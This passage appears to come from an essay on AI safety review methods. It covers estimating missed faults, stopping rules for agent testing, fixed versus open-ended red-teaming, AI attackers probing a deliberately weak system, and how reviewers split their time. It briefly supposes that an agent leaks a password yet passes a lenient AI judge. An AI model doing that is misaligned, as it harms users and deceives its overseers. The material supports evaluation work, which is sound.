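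El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors, and one of their cases closely resembles two reviewers using a shared list. The document has 30 faults. Each inspector has a 72 per cent chance of finding each of the ten easy faults and an 8 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. They estimated the total number of faults with Chapman's formula, which works even if the inspectors share no findings. On average the two inspectors find about 12 faults, and the typical estimate of the total is 14, so the inspectors would conclude that about two faults remained when there were actually about 18.

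A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company repeats any inspection that finds less than 57 per cent of the faults. If the inspectors have found 20 of 30 faults and the estimated total is 24, the company rightly moves on. Across the simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the common practice of never repeating an inspection, though that is a low standard. In the case that resembles a shared list, the inspectors would typically stop because they believed they had found 88 per cent of the faults, when they had found 41 per cent.

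Dividing the work between reviewers causes the opposite error. If one looks only for security problems and the other only for bad advice, they will share few findings however thorough they are, and the estimate will be far too high, so a high estimate shouldn't alarm them. Nor should reviewers who share a list treat a low estimate as a reason to stop. The method works best when reviewers explore the whole system independently. It needs at least four of them, and probably few AI reviews could afford that many.

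### A stopping rule for testing agents

Evaluators who test an AI agent can instead run it thousands of times and track how often it fails in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop. The rule calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The limit stays valid even if testers check it after every run and stop once it is low enough, a practice that would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

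The rule works like a running bet that this chance is already below a threshold. In a simplified version with a threshold of 10 per cent, the tester starts with one point. The tester multiplies the points by 1.05 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.55 after each session with one. The tester may stop at 20 points, which limits the chance of stopping too early to at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 points takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, and each new kind of failure adds about 13 more.

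Li and colleagues tried their full method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a correct label, to get the limit below 10 per cent, which still means that as many as one session in ten might bring a new kind of failure. When an AI model did most of the labelling, 896 correct labels were enough, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

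The rule has two weaknesses that matter for blind spots. First, the test sessions have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, so testers who never try Spanish learn nothing about Spanish-speaking customers. Second, somebody has to recognise the failures. This experiment counted a session as free of failures if an AI judge gave it a success score of at least 70, so an agent that finished its task well but also leaked a password might have passed.

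### When consistency deserves more weight

Fixed tests matter most when someone will compare the results. A regulator checking whether this year's model is safer than last year's needs the same tasks and the same scoring both times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies this point to attack success rates, the share of attempts in which testers get a model to misbehave. If the testers used harder attacks this year, a higher rate doesn't show that the model has become more vulnerable.

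Fairness is another reason for consistency, especially when a bad result brings a penalty. Suppose two banks use the same chatbot, but only one bank's reviewer thinks to try it in Spanish and finds a problem. Fining that bank alone would punish it for having the better reviewer. A regulator could base routine penalties on the fixed items, which every company knows in advance, and treat an open-ended finding as a reason to test both banks. If the problem is dangerous, the regulator should act before finishing the comparison.

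Fixed tests also suit known and fairly common hazards, because a clean result is informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives harmful answers to either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts, a run of 458 prompts without a harmful answer multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. A benchmark of ordinary size can include that many prompts.

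### When coverage deserves more weight

For rare harms, where the two possible rates might be one in 100,000 and half that, the same tenfold change takes about 460,000 clean prompts. Reviewers would learn almost nothing about a catastrophic failure this rare by adding a few hundred items to a benchmark.

Kaur instead proposes a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If a skilled tester could make an unsafe model misbehave in 90 per cent of attempts and a safe one in only 10 per cent, a single failed attempt would shift the odds ninefold towards the model being safe. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows them for real testers. But the example is a good reason to spend money on testers who adapt to the system, and to check that their methods don't succeed as often against safe models as against unsafe ones.

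New kinds of system are the other clear case for coverage. People wrote most of the existing items for earlier systems, so c is uncertain and probably low. For example, a list written for chatbots would include little about what an agent might do with a company's payment system.

Reviewers face the same choice when they pick automated testing tools. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into a deliberately weak computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85 per cent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in only 56 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be better for confirming that a known hole is still open, and GPT-4o-mini for looking for other ways in. But the experiment used only one target, so it can't show that GPT-4o-mini would find more holes in other systems.

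### What the remedies cost

Reserving time for open-ended work means missing some listed problems. Imagine a reviewer with 20 days and a system with 60 listed and 40 unlisted problems. Each day, the reviewer can find 15 per cent of the remaining listed problems by working through the list, or 5 per cent of the remaining unlisted ones by exploring. The reviewer would find nine problems on the first day on the list and two on the first day of exploration, but only 1.3 on the thirteenth day on the list, compared with 1.4 on the eighth day of exploration. The reviewer therefore finds the most problems by spending 12 days on the list and eight exploring. Compared with spending all 20 days on the list, this misses about six more listed problems but finds about 13 unlisted ones. If unlisted problems are five times as serious, the best division is five days on the list and 15 exploring.

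This calculation determines how much time each kind of work gets, but not which should come first. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to start with the open-ended work. The contract should also reserve the open-ended days for that work, because a reviewer who falls behind will otherwise use them to finish the compulsory items.

Giving reviewers different lists reduces repeated work. In the model, three reviewers who all check an item find the problem 99 per cent of the time, two find it 96 per cent of the time, and one finds it 80 per cent of the time. A team of three could therefore assign each item to only two people, which would free a third of the time it spends on lists and lower detection by three points. Assigning each item to one person would free two thirds of that time, but 80 per cent detection is too low for a serious known hazard.

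The team also has to write the separate lists, and it can no longer compare all its members item by item. It may recover some of the time by having one person merge the written findings instead of holding meetings, which brought no net gain in Porter and Votta's experiments.

**Rotating items** makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test and lets reviewers add problems from recent incidents. An evaluator with a list of 20 items might keep 14 and replace six each year. Comparisons over time would then use only the 14, and someone would have to write and try out six new items annually. All companies should get the same six in a given year so that their results are easier to compare. Rotation does little for coverage if the new items are only reworded versions of the old ones.

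**Stating what nobody examined** is the quickest remedy and might take half a day. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that reports identify significant risks that the team knowingly left alone. Listing them doesn't uncover further problems, but it may keep readers from assuming that a risk the report doesn't mention was tested for and not found, and it gives the next team a place to start. Reviewers can list only the omissions they know about, so the report should also describe the test conditions precisely, as on an audit card.
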